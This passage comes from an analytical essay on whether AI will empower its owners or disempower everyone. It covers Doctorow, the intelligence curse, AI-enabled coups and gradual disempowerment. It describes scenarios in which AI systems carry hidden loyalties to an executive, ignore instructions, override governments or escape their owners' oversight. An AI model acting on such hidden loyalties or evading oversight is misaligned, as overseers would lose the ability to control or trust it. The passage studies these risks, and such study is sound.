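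The writer also took the blame, which made him what Doctorow calls an accountability sink, a phrase borrowed from the author Dan Davies. Science and technology studies (STS) scholars have a similar idea, the moral crumple zone. Doctorow gives the example of radiologists. A hospital could use AI as a second reader to catch tumours its doctors have missed, but he expects the technology to be sold as a way to dismiss nine out of ten radiologists and save $20 million a year, with half of the savings going to the AI company. The remaining radiologists must check the software's diagnoses as fast as it produces them. Their attention drifts because the software is nearly always right, but they sign the diagnoses and are held responsible for any tumour it misses. In *The Reverse Centaur*, the software engineer Blodgett (2026) recognises the same arrangement in his own trade. He is happy to give tedious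 tasks to an AI assistant, but finds it depressing when agents write all the code and engineers only check it.

The manager at the imaginary retailer, who looks only at the price changes the software flags, could end up in the same position. Both camps would say that she no longer controls the prices. Doctorow would add that her employer set her workload and could hire nine more managers to share it. The two camps disagree about whether the employer could do that and stay in business, and Doctorow's examples don't settle it.

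### Why a bad product is enough

AI does not have to do a job well to serve those who own it. In a podcast episode named after Doctorow's June 2026 book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, Rozenshtein, Klonick and colleagues (2026) introduce his argument as being more about an investment bubble and new arrangements of work than about what the technology can do. Doctorow thinks AI mostly cannot replace people, but a worker can lose her job once a good salesman convinces her manager that it can. Investors have to believe it too. In a speech quoted by Willison (2025), Doctorow says AI companies promise investors that a boss will fire a worker, keep half her salary and give the other half to the AI company.

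The AI Now Institute makes a similar argument about the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk ran inside the US government in 2025. In the institute's view, it doesn't matter whether the team really used AI, because the promise of AI was enough to help justify dismissing civil servants and collecting personal data from across federal agencies.

This argument works only where the harm from failure falls on someone other than the firm, or reaches the firm late. Otherwise, a firm that replaces good staff with bad software should lose customers to one that keeps its staff. A missed tumour harms the patient and ruins the radiologist before it affects the hospital's finances, and New Yorkers had no other city government to turn to. By contrast, a restaurant that served bad food on an AI's advice would learn of the mistake within a week.

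Doctorow expects the owners to lose out eventually. He predicts that the bubble will burst and most AI companies will fail, and that by then the workers AI replaced will be long gone and unable to resume the work. This fits oddly with the claim that AI serves its owners, because employers who cannot get their old staff back have lost the ability to reverse their own decision. Gradual-disempowerment theorists fear the same loss, but they expect it because the software works too well to give up, whereas Doctorow thinks it hardly works at all.

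Doctorow's critics think he has misjudged the technology. Miessler (2025), in *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, compares him to someone in the 1990s who thought that nobody would use the internet. If Miessler is right, Doctorow's forecast of a collapse is doubtful, but his point about ownership still holds. Software that really did the work of nine radiologists would save the hospital just as much money and leave the nine with even less bargaining power.

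### "The acts of people and corporations"

The critics' fourth step is about language. On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied three days later in the statement DAIR published. The four, known for a 2021 paper on language models usually called "Stochastic Parrots", wrote that the harms of AI follow from "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems".

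They objected in particular to the letter's phrase "powerful digital minds". They argued that such words lead people to imagine someone behind the text, so users trust the system too readily and blame it for harms that its builders should answer for. They also rejected the idea that AI development is a race and people can control only its speed. In their view, companies had decided to build ever larger models because they expected to profit, and regulation could change those decisions. The four did agree with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify machine-made media. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further and treat "AI" itself as a marketing term that lumps together quite different kinds of automation.

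Critics worry about cases like the immigration score, or a packer who hears only that "the system" has cut her shift.

### From today's systems to later ones

Even if every step of the critics' argument is true, it shows who deploys AI now and who profits from it, but not that the same people would keep control of far more capable systems. The critics' evidence comes from warehouse quotas, a risk score and a city chatbot, and in each case somebody could have changed the settings or switched the system off. These systems were narrow, and people still knew how to do the work without them. Owners may find it much harder to overrule an agent that runs most of a company if they have already dismissed everyone who could do its work.

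The critics' own writing gives some reason to doubt that owners could control AI. The AI Now Institute warns that AI agents are more autonomous and complex than earlier systems, which makes human oversight even weaker. Some firms also adopt AI for fear of falling behind. Weak oversight and competitive pressure are two of the main premises of the view that AI systems themselves disempower humans. The institute draws a different conclusion because it thinks that organised workers and strict laws can relieve the pressure.

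The claim about accountability doesn't show that owners control AI either. Gebru and her co-authors argue that builders ought to answer for the harm. But the owner of a chemical plant ought to answer for a leak even if he can't stop it, and companies could likewise be fully responsible for AI systems they no longer control. Someone who holds the AI-power view can therefore accept everything the 2023 statement says about responsibility.

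### Warnings that suit the firms

Many critics reply that worrying about future machines does harm now. Gebru and her co-authors complained that the open letter ignored exploited workers, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. Brennan and colleagues add that the fear flatters the firms, since a product that might destroy the world must be very powerful. They quote OpenAI's remark that it is hard to fathom how much human-level AI could help society, and equally hard to imagine how much it could damage it. They think such warnings also encourage the idea of an arms race with China and reduce public debate to whether AI should go faster or slower.

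There is good evidence that firms profit from talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can do most of what people can. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, has dismissed the climate impact of data centres, arguing that people will not manage to solve climate change anyway but AGI might. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. But these are promises about AGI, and the critics' claim is about warnings. Brennan and colleagues offer much less evidence for that claim. They do not measure whether warnings attract investment, or whether people who worry about future systems care less about warehouse workers. The 2023 letter also fits their claim poorly, because the pause it asked for would have stopped the leading developers from training their next models.

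Even a proven motive would not make the warnings false. A drug company that profits from public fear of a disease may be right about the disease. But the motive does affect how far the company's word can be trusted. If an AI executive would call his product dangerous whether or not he had grounds to, his saying so is no evidence either way, and one has to look at the systems themselves. A warning counts for more when it comes from someone with nothing to gain by it. Gebru and her co-authors say that academics are not in that position, because most academics depend financially on Silicon Valley. That is a reason to be less willing to take academics at their word, but it does not refute their arguments.

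Owners also have a motive to claim that their systems are under control, since customers and regulators want to hear it. The view that AI serves its owners depends on that claim being true, so the critics have as much reason as anyone to check it.

*Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, a review by a long-standing admirer of Doctorow's work, disputes his claim that the risk from AI is invented. Its author discloses that an AI model helped draft that part of the review, particularly the technical references. A suspicious reader could point out that the model's maker benefits if people believe the conclusion, but would still have to look up the references to find out whether the conclusion is right.

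## How could AI let a few people do without everyone else?

Doctorow thinks people can lose their jobs to AI that isn't any good at those jobs. Other writers reach the owner-power view from the opposite assumption, that AI will be able to do almost any work better and more cheaply than people. They worry that ordinary people would then lose bargaining power. Rulers and employers could do very little without workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have had to give these people some of what they wanted. If machines could take over all of those roles, a few people could run a company or a country without anyone else's agreement.

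### Why the powerful have had to bargain

In *When We Are No Longer Needed*, von Knebel (2025) asks why an elite would give the vote to people who might use it to tax the elite. He answers that withholding it became too damaging to the elite. By the late nineteenth century, owners of capital in Britain and the United States depended on educated workers, and unions had made those workers harder to suppress. Industrial growth also meant the elite had less to lose by sharing power. The poor had once demanded the landlords' land, but in an industrial economy their interests overlapped more with those of the rich.

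AI could reverse both changes. If wealth becomes more unequal, the rich have more to lose from a vote on taxes. If machines do the work and even the policing, the rich can ignore voters with less risk. Von Knebel accepts that this may not happen, because some earlier machines strengthened workers' position by making them more productive.

Weapons have shifted power in a similar way. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) cites research by McInnes and colleagues on ancient armies. Bronze was scarce, so only a small class of charioteers had bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Once smiths could work iron, rulers could arm a large part of the population. Massed infantry replaced the charioteers, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. Drones that needed no soldiers would be more like bronze, because rulers could fight without arming much of the population.

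Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, said in an 80,000 Hours interview that labour has been a dependable source of leverage because rulers can confiscate people's land or savings but not their ability to work. Large projects have therefore needed many people's cooperation. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atom bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million.

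Money can't easily replace that cooperation. Drago and Laine point out that talented people are rare, that employers struggle to recognise them, and that many care more about their own work than about salary. A company that owned an AI mathematician could make a thousand copies of it and have them check dull code. If AI can replace labour in general, the rich will be able to buy results much more easily, and everyone else will lose the leverage they get from being able to withhold their work.

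Kulveit and colleagues built a wider theory on the same idea. They use the term "implicit alignment" for the tendency of institutions to serve people because the institutions need their work, taxes and cooperation.

### States that live on oil

A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource, usually oil, and little from taxing what its people earn. Many such states grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to put every government in a similar position. They define the intelligence curse as the loss of any incentive to invest in people once powerful organisations can get their income from AI.

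They expect the process to begin inside companies, which would first stop hiring junior staff and then lay off one level of employees after another. As wages disappeared, governments would depend on taxes from AI companies and the businesses that use their systems. A state that gained nothing from educated workers would have no financial reason to pay for schools, even though most parents would still want human teachers for their children. A government that taxed AI companies heavily to give everyone an income might fall behind rivals that did not.

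Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how differently rulers can treat people they do not need. Drago and Laine take the comparison from the political scientists Eibl and Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each was then ruled by one autocrat for decades. Both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, they fell from 263 to 109.

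Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to how much each ruler had to fear revolt. An autocrat builds clinics if he faces a credible threat of revolt, and otherwise can neglect everyone outside his circle. So people in an oil state keep some bargaining power, because they can still rebel. Drago and Laine reply that AI might remove this threat too, since a government with good enough surveillance and cheap drones could find rebels early and defeat them.

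Norway is the usual counterexample. It has invested its oil income in a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian, and it is among the richest and happiest countries. Drago and Laine attribute this to the stable democracy and honest civil service that Norway had before it found oil. They cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with relatively strong democracies did not. Drago and Laine doubt that many countries could copy Norway, because so few are as well governed and freedom has been declining around the world for 19 years.

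Drago and Laine's figures suggest that institutions matter more than their comparison with resource states allows. They write that a sign of the intelligence curse taking hold will be government revenue that looks more like a resource state's than that of the average OECD country, where corporate taxes brought in 11.5 per cent of revenue in 2022. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third from mining. By this test the resource curse should be almost as strong in Norway as in Congo, yet nearly three quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Congo has also had wars and authoritarian governments, which the World Bank blames for its humanitarian crisis, so minerals may not be the main cause of its poverty. A country that already has a working democracy when AI arrives may have more in common with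 Norway.

AI could be worse than oil in other ways. An oil state still needs soldiers and officials, and some workers to get the oil to the port. Oil also runs out, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to develop the rest of its economy. AI would not run out, and with good enough robots it could replace the soldiers and officials too.

Oil states sell to foreigners, many of whom earn wages, but an economy that had automated all work everywhere would have no wage earners to buy what it produced. Drago and Laine argue that the owners would have expensive aims of their own, such as taking territory or colonising Mars, and could trade land, energy and robots with one another. This shows that the economy could keep running, but not that the owners would choose to leave everyone else out of it.

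The comparison with oil states is also little help in predicting who would hold the most power. Rulers of oil states usually control the oil, but most governments do not own the AI systems they would tax. A state that relied on taxes from a few AI companies would have to bargain with them instead of with its citizens. The companies' chief executives might then gain power over the government as well as over their former workers.

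(Drago may have a commercial interest in the remedy he and Laine propose, which includes giving individuals AI of their own. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), he co-founded a company called Workshop Labs that takes a privacy-preserving approach to AI.)

### A coup without soldiers

The intelligence curse can take hold without anyone seeking power, but *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how someone could use AI to seize it deliberately. Anyone who wants to overthrow a government today needs many people to help and many more to stand aside. The report identifies three ways AI could remove that need: AI workers loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the best systems.

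Hadshar gives one example of open loyalty to a leader and one of hidden loyalty. In the first, a head of state could insist on AI systems that obey him personally instead of the law, and put them to work in the army and the civil service. If he later cancelled an election, the people who might have refused to help would no longer be in their jobs.

The chief executive of an AI company could do something similar in secret by telling the company's current AI to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation, which would pass it on to the one after. If the government bought these systems for its armed forces, he could eventually give them orders that overrode the government's. He might never need to give such orders openly, because it could be enough for the systems to ignore certain instructions.

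Exclusive access makes both plans easier. If only a few people can use the most capable AI, nobody else has tools good enough to discover a hidden loyalty. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that a country or company with a large enough lead could hack another country's military AI, or plan and persuade so much better than its opponents that it would not need an army.

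The historical evidence for such plans is mixed. A few battalions have sometimes seized a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene, but coups almost never happen in mature democracies. The argument therefore depends on whether AI would remove what has prevented coups there, which we can't learn from past coups. Hadshar admits that the scenarios may sound far-fetched and hopes that armed forces will be careful about using autonomous weapons, but thinks a war or an arms race could make them hurry. Inspectors might also detect hidden loyalties before anyone could use them. Even after a successful coup, the leader would control only one government and be far from controlling the world.

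### Elections that settle very little

Power concentration means that a small group of people gains lasting control over decisions that many people used to share. Hadshar expects it to result from a mix of deliberate power grabs, growing inequality and people's declining ability to understand events, which make one another worse. Wealth buys political influence, for example, and people who cannot follow what is happening are less able to resist.

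The 80,000 Hours profile describes a fictional company, Apex AI. In 2029 its AI learns to do AI research as well as human scientists, and the US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a secret council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's computer systems. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. When the president tries to stop Apex from merging with a rival, the council's economic models, which run on Apex's technology, predict economic collapse, and he backs down. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers about the merger hear that it is in the national interest. By 2035 the executives could seize the council by force, but they don't need to.

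In this story elections continue, and Hadshar doubts that a country like the United States would ever take away the vote. In her December 2025 interview with Qureshi, she describes small groups within the parties choosing candidates with the help of biased AI systems that technology companies run. Nobody has a job, so the candidates compete over who will hand out the most, and voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Kulveit and colleagues would call this relative disempowerment, except that somebody is still in charge.

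Nearly everyone would lose from such an outcome, including most people who are powerful today, so they have reason to cooperate to prevent it, but Hadshar thinks they may not understand what is happening in time. Qureshi objected that people would surely distrust what a company's AI told them about the company. Hadshar replied that events may move so fast that journalists and judges have to use AI to keep up. She granted that if the information became bad enough, people might stop using these systems, which would avert some of the worst outcomes. Her scenario therefore requires AI that misleads people about what matters to its owners but is otherwise reliable enough that people keep using it.

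Oligarchs might not keep their power for long. Rivals helped bring down Nazi Germany by defeating it in war and the Soviet Union by outcompeting it economically. Hadshar worries that a single world power would have no rivals, or that several powers might use AI to enforce a permanent division of the world among them, though she says it isn't clear that such enforcement is technically possible.

Hadshar offers Apex's story as an illustration rather than as evidence. She told 80,000 Hours that if AI stopped improving, she would expect power to become moderately concentrated, within the range seen in history. Extreme concentration depends on AI that can do most or all human work. She also thinks AI tools could work against concentration by helping the many people who each still have a little leverage to use it together.

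### Fortunes after the last wage

Drago and Laine report a model by the economists Korinek and Suh in which wages collapse as AI takes over the remaining tasks, and a growing share of what the economy produces goes to the owners of capital. In another version, there are some tasks AI can't take over, and wages fall sharply but later recover. The result therefore depends on whether any work remains that only people can do.

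Drago and Laine also cite the researcher Matthew Barnett, who gives several reasons why wages might fall even in a rich economy. If AI greatly increases the supply of labour, machines and buildings become scarce by comparison, and their owners collect more of the proceeds. Land is scarcer still, since nobody can make more of it. AI systems could also compete for work at wages too low for people to live on. Barnett guesses there is roughly a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence before 2045, and a two in three chance before 2125.

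In an essay that became a chapter of *The Intelligence Curse*, Laine argued that AI would keep the same families rich, which low wages alone would not do. Today some people start with nothing and overtake heirs by founding a company or making a discovery. If AI does all of that work better, only those who already have capital can get results, and the distribution of wealth stays as it was when the last jobs disappeared. Laine cites *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality, for the claim that large reductions in inequality have come only from total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics.

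The writer Scott Alexander replied to Laine's essay in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He first states the argument more precisely. If everyone has equally good AI investment advisers, everyone earns the same rate of return. Someone with $1 million and someone with $1,000 might both double their money every year, but the first would always be a thousand times richer.

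Alexander then gives eight reasons to doubt this. He admits that some are science fiction, including the point that there are 3,000 billionaires and 400 billion stars in the galaxy. One concerns people who start with no capital but receive a basic income of $50,000 a year. If investments grow a thousandfold in the first year, anyone who saves half of that income will have $25 million at the start of the second. The largest gap might then be between people who began saving early and those born centuries later. This only helps if governments pay the basic income.

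He thinks another of his objections, that governments will intervene, is "pretty likely" to come true. Voters who reject a wealth tax today may feel differently about taxing rich people who don't work and live for ever. To shrink old fortunes relative to the economy, the tax only has to push their return below the economy's growth rate. If a fortune earned 2 per cent a year after tax while the economy grew by 5 per cent, its share of the economy would halve in about 24 years.

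This is a good answer to the claim that wealth must stay where it is, but it assumes that governments will still respond to voters. Alexander knows that cheap AI labour gives governments less reason to respond, but he expects existing democracies to last at least for a while. If *The Great Leveler* is right, peaceful voting has never reduced inequality on this scale. But Norway's voters kept control of their oil income, and Alexander's tax would need to work only once, before the newly rich had captured the state. He and Laine disagree mostly about whether voters would act in time.

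### Who would be giving the orders?

Each of these writers mostly assumes that the few remain in command of their AI. Alexander, for instance, wants somebody to check whether AI companies instruct their systems to obey the company or the US government when the two conflict. He thinks a polite letter from the White House might be enough to change the instruction, and that the change could matter enormously. It would matter only if the systems followed the instruction. Elsewhere in the same Astral Codex Ten essay, he warns that people never really know how well aligned an AI is and may want to be able to switch it off.

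Drago and Laine are cautious about the same assumption, describing the powerful actors of the future as "likely human-controlled (at least for a while)". In the last stage of their account of layoffs, some boards find that AI runs the company better than the chief executive does, and dismiss the chief executive too. They call this their most speculative step and hope that human judgement and local knowledge will prevent it. If it happened at the imaginary retailer, the directors would keep the legal right to run the company, but everything they knew about it would come from the system they were supposed to direct.

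A successful coup could leave its leader in the same position. He would have to trust his AI systems with the army and the civil service when he no longer had loyal people to watch those systems. The executive who planted a hidden loyalty would know what he had told the AI to do, and might have better tools for checking it than any outside inspector. But his plan would work only if a loyalty could stay hidden from people looking for it, and the AI might also have one that he had not planted.

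## Why might the owners lose control as well?

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that rulers and owners could lose control along with everyone else. They published a shorter version, *Position* (2025), at that summer's International Conference on Machine Learning. *Gradual Empowerment?*, a sceptical post on the blog Marginal Revolution, points out that they are not claiming a few rich people will own all the AI.

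### The six claims

1. Economies, cultures and states give people much of what they want at present, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. Two things keep these systems serving people. People make deliberate choices, such as voting and buying, and the systems also depend on people's work and thought, which produces implicit alignment.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
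4. Where the systems already reward results that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so losing influence over one speeds up the loss of influence over the others.
6. If people lose influence over all of them together, they lose it for good, and may in the end be unable to secure even what they need to live.

Implicit alignment is easy to overlook because every large society has had it. Suppose a ruler orders the tax office to seize his critics' homes. He needs clerks to do it, and some will refuse, others will deliberately lose the paperwork, and one may ring a newspaper. The clerks act as a safeguard even though nobody appointed them as one, and software that did their jobs perfectly would remove that safeguard without anyone voting to abolish it.

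The fourth claim is that AI could make incentives that were already bad more harmful. A games company earns more from players who cannot stop playing. Its designers may hold back because they are a little ashamed of that, or may just not be very good at exploiting it. Neither would limit an AI system that tested thousands of versions a day.

Marginal Revolution asks when humans were ever in control. It's a fair question about the first claim, since nobody controls the world economy and most people who have ever lived had little say in how they were ruled. But the argument requires only that people now have some influence they could lose.

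None of the six claims distinguishes owners from everyone else. A political-economy critic could accept the first three and conclude that the owners will end up in control.

### Economy, culture and state

People influence the economy as workers and as customers who spend their wages. Shops stock what workers like because workers have money to spend. If AI does the work, more of the spending comes from shareholders and from firms that buy from other firms, and production shifts towards what those buyers want. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over economic decisions, such as what to invest in, as well as labour.

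This could begin while people still have their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, contends that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. Such a team might win because it is faster, even if its work reflects human values less well than the work of unaided people would. A buyer at the imaginary retailer who accepts every suggestion her software makes still has a job, but her judgement no longer affects what the shop sells.

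The argument about culture is that ways of life used to lose ground to others if they left their followers unable to work or feed themselves. The cultures that survived were therefore at least compatible with keeping people alive and productive. If AI does the work, a society can prosper even while its beliefs and entertainment harm its members. AI systems would also make much of the culture, and could do so faster than people can judge its effects on them.

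*Memetic Capture* (2026) puts culture first in the sequence, because people get from it the values they use to govern the economy and the state. The paper claims that social media recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions, but it cites only one work, from 2014, which is thin support. The argument for putting culture first doesn't depend on that example, because people who come to want different things will vote and spend differently, however much political and economic power they still have.

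The state depends on taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues, too, compare a government that no longer needs them to one funded by oil. They also describe how politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them, and what the law already says, while much of the enforcement might be automatic. Ministers would keep the right to decide, but they would depend on the systems to understand what they were deciding. This is the first point in the argument where powerful people, as well as ordinary ones, appear to lose some control.

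### How one loss speeds up another

Economic power affects what people hear and what politicians decide, and changes in culture affect how people vote and spend. Suppose firms run largely by AI come to pay most of a country's taxes. Legislators hesitate to slow those firms down, so the firms replace their staff faster. People without work spend more of the day with AI companions, and some begin to think that restrictions on AI are cruel. They vote for candidates who will lift the restrictions, and the firms grow further.

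People normally use one of these systems to correct another. For example, voters get the state to break up a monopoly, or journalists expose a corrupt ministry. This works only if people still have influence over the system doing the correcting, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken that influence in all three systems at about the same time.

Even so, losses that reinforce one another may not add up to a total loss. Suppose people lose ten points of influence over the economy, and each loss causes another, half its size, somewhere else. The losses run 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and never total more than 20. If each loss instead causes a slightly larger one, the losses continue until people have no influence left. The sixth claim depends on something like this second case. The paper describes how the losses could spread but does not estimate how strongly each one drives the next.

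*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026), a speculative workshop paper, turns a similar argument into equations and simulates it. In the simulation, institutions permanently lose the capacity to contest AI's decisions within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if governments adopt standard safeguards. But Sahoo built the feedback into the model, along with a threshold below which capacity does not recover. The dates follow from those assumptions, so they are not evidence that real institutions behave this way.

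### What competition does to owners

All of this could happen while shareholders grew richer and kept control of their companies. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique that accepts much of the paper, finds little argument in it that everyone would lose control if AI systems are aligned with the people who run them. The argument applies to owners only if oversight slows work down, rivals who drop it win, and AI does more than anyone can inspect. It also depends on culture changing what owners want, and on an institution's AI serving the institution rather than the person who runs it. The paper supports some of these claims much better than others.

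Kulveit and colleagues argue that oversight slows decisions, which is hard to deny. If the retailer's manager approves every price, customers have to wait for the new ones. The paper also argues that institutions may come to see human decisions as inefficient, or even as a security risk.

Owners could hand over supervision to AI too. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) explains that company law lets owners delegate to managers because managers can respond to unplanned events. A machine that keeps recalculating the best decision could do the same, and a second machine could monitor the first. According to the article, running a business without human oversight may eventually be efficient and common in certain fields, and the legal duties of loyalty and care, which stop managers from abusing their discretion, would then matter less. At this stage, delegation might strengthen shareholders,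 because they would no longer have to worry about a chief executive pursuing her own goals.

The paper only partly supports its claim that rivals who drop oversight will win. It gives reasons to expect pressure to drop oversight but doesn't specify how strong that pressure would be, and the claim depends a good deal on its strength.

Suppose cautious owners, who keep human oversight, hold 90 per cent of all assets, and their assets grow by 10 per cent a year. Owners who delegate decisions to AI hold the other 10 per cent, which grows by 15 per cent a year. After *t* years the cautious owners have 9 × (1.10 ÷ 1.15)^*t* times as much as the others, so their share of the total falls to about 79 per cent after 20 years and 49 per cent after 50. If the delegating owners' assets grew by 11 per cent a year instead of 15, the cautious owners would keep their majority for more than 240 years.

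After 50 years, the cautious owners have 117 times what they started with, and people also own the other half of the world's assets. The example shows wealth moving from some owners to others. This disempowers owners as a group only if the delegated assets also stop serving the people who own them.

Owners who delegate to AI systems might keep control of only part of their assets. Suppose the delegated assets still grow by 15 per cent a year, but the portion that their owners can redirect or withdraw grows by only 11 per cent. Each owner still does better than under oversight, and so has a reason to delegate. After 50 years, they can direct about 17 per cent of what they own on paper. Competition would have rewarded them for a choice that left most of their property outside their control. But the example assumes the gap between 15 and 11 per cent, which the rest of the argument has to explain.

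Owners who saw this coming might still fail to agree among themselves to keep oversight. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a co-author says that even AI representatives fully aligned with each person would not necessarily solve such collective action problems. If ten retailers each had a perfectly loyal agent, each agent could truthfully tell its owner that all ten would be safer if they slowed down together, but that any retailer that slowed down alone would go bankrupt.

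Marginal Revolution argues that AI systems in China and America probably won't ever collude against humans, so checks and balances should last. But the retailers' trouble comes from a failure to collude. Rivalry among many owners and systems makes it harder for any one of them to take over, so the objection is stronger against power concentration than against a process driven by rivalry.

### What owners can inspect and what they want

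The paper gives little argument for its claim that people won't be able to keep up with checking AI's work. The claim is a reasonable guess, since the imaginary agent already changes more prices in a day than office staff could read. But people have always owned things they don't understand. One of Kulveit and colleagues told a reader that he had very little sense of what his own shares were doing, and that many chief executives seem not to know most of what goes on in their companies. The reader answered that companies still do more or less what shareholders want, and that people happily go on buying shares.

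Ignorance is different from loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes a similar point about delegation, since people hand over decisions all the time and keep ways to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. On its account, neither dependence alone nor a temporary loss of control is enough for disempowerment. People would also have to lose every realistic means of regaining their influence. A shareholder who can't follow the accounts but can sell the shares still has one such means, though it would help him less if every other company he could invest in ran on the same kind of system.

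Kulveit and colleagues give a good reason to think that culture could drift in harmful directions once people no longer have to be productive. They don't show that the drift would affect the rich and powerful too, or that these people would fail to notice it. There is some reason to think it could affect them, because owners watch the same films as other people and send their children to the same sort of school as other owners. If a generation of heirs grew up believing that AI systems deserved to run the world, they might hand over the family company with a clear conscience. It isn't obvious whether they would have lost control or given it away.

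Many readers of the paper object that if every AI system did what its user wanted, users would ask about dangers ahead and get honest answers. One commenter suspects that people's wishes conflict too much for this to work. Someone may want a good future but also want to avoid thinking very hard or having their beliefs disturbed. An AI system that follows the second wish is obeying its user, who may still end up miserable or dead. An owner could lose control this way by telling his agent not to bother him with bad news. The commenter adds that developers could build systems that push people towards wiser choices, but it would then be harder to say that the user is in control.

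The remaining argument is that an institution's AI serves the institution and not its head. The paper gives little argument for this. It is plausible for a chief executive, who is an employee. An agent instructed to protect the company might report her to the board for falsifying her expenses, and most people would welcome that. It is less plausible for shareholders, because the company is supposed to exist for their benefit. They would lose control only if the agent put the company's growth ahead of paying them and they couldn't replace the directors who allowed it. For governments, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds no explanation of why a state with aligned AI would begin to act against the people formally in charge of it.

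### A society that fights back

Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, makes the fullest sociological criticism of the theory in *Why do we need social singularity?* He objects that people in the theory hardly do anything. He examines the paper by Kulveit and colleagues together with a related scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He argues that both include only feedback that makes matters worse, so that each loss leads to another and alarm at a loss never leads to a strike, a boycott or a new law that reverses it.

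Jedlička thinks history makes such passivity unlikely. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the early 1830s. People now resist AI through hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data, and collective bargaining. The Writers Guild of America, for example, demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were.

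Jedlička also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere, whereas Kulveit and colleagues write of a "global and permanent" disempowerment. He expects AI to spread at different speeds under different institutions, with different results. The European Union, for example, has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's Communist Party tightly controls companies and what people may say about them.

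He himself proposes that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could set off the upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity". People act on what they expect, as when depositors who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. With AI, though, people might prevent the outcome they fear, if enough of them expected to be disempowered and organised against it early enough.

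Kulveit and colleagues have several possible answers. Their theory does include forces that correct the course of events, since voting and consumer choice are in the second claim, but they predict that those forces will weaken. Strikes hurt an employer who needs the strikers, and the theory is about a time when employers won't need them. Jedlička himself notes that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-enhanced security forces to keep a revolution in check, although he thinks they treat the matter only in passing. Differences between countries may not help, because a cautious country could end up like the cautious owners, keeping its oversight while its share of the world's wealth and weapons shrank. The two sides agree that warnings can prompt action, since Kulveit and colleagues propose measures against gradual disempowerment and presumably hope that somebody will act on them.

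The answer about strikes holds for a revolt that comes late but is much weaker for one that comes early. Writers could bargain over AI in 2023 because studios still needed writers. If people act on what they expect to happen, as Jedlička says, they may act while their employers still depend on them. He doesn't claim that they would succeed. He admits that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, and that a movement the authorities suppress can leave the existing order stronger for decades. He also allows that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them. His paper doesn't specify what conditions would make resistance decisive, so it makes a better case that the outcome is open than that it is unlikely.

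His criticism is also more about workers and citizens than about owners. In the conflict he imagines, AI entrepreneurs and the people whose livelihoods depend on AI form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" that defends the system against those it has displaced. Owners in that bloc would have a strong reason to automate their guards and informants as fast as they could, because human guards might sympathise with the displaced. The owners could win the conflict and end up more dependent on their AI systems than before.

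## Does owning AI systems mean controlling what they do?

An owner can depend on someone without losing control to them. Shareholders have depended on hired managers for well over a century, and lawyers and economists have argued for most of that time about which group controls the company. Much of what they worked out also applies to AI agents.

### Shareholders and managers

Owning a business once meant both taking its profits and deciding what it did. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that large companies had separated the two. When a company sells its shares to hundreds of thousands of people, no single shareholder holds enough to decide what it does. Berle and Means held that control belongs to whoever can in practice choose the board of directors, which is usually the existing management when shareholders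 are scattered. They estimated that managers controlled 44 per cent of the 200 largest American companies outside banking, and that those companies held 58 per cent of the group's wealth.

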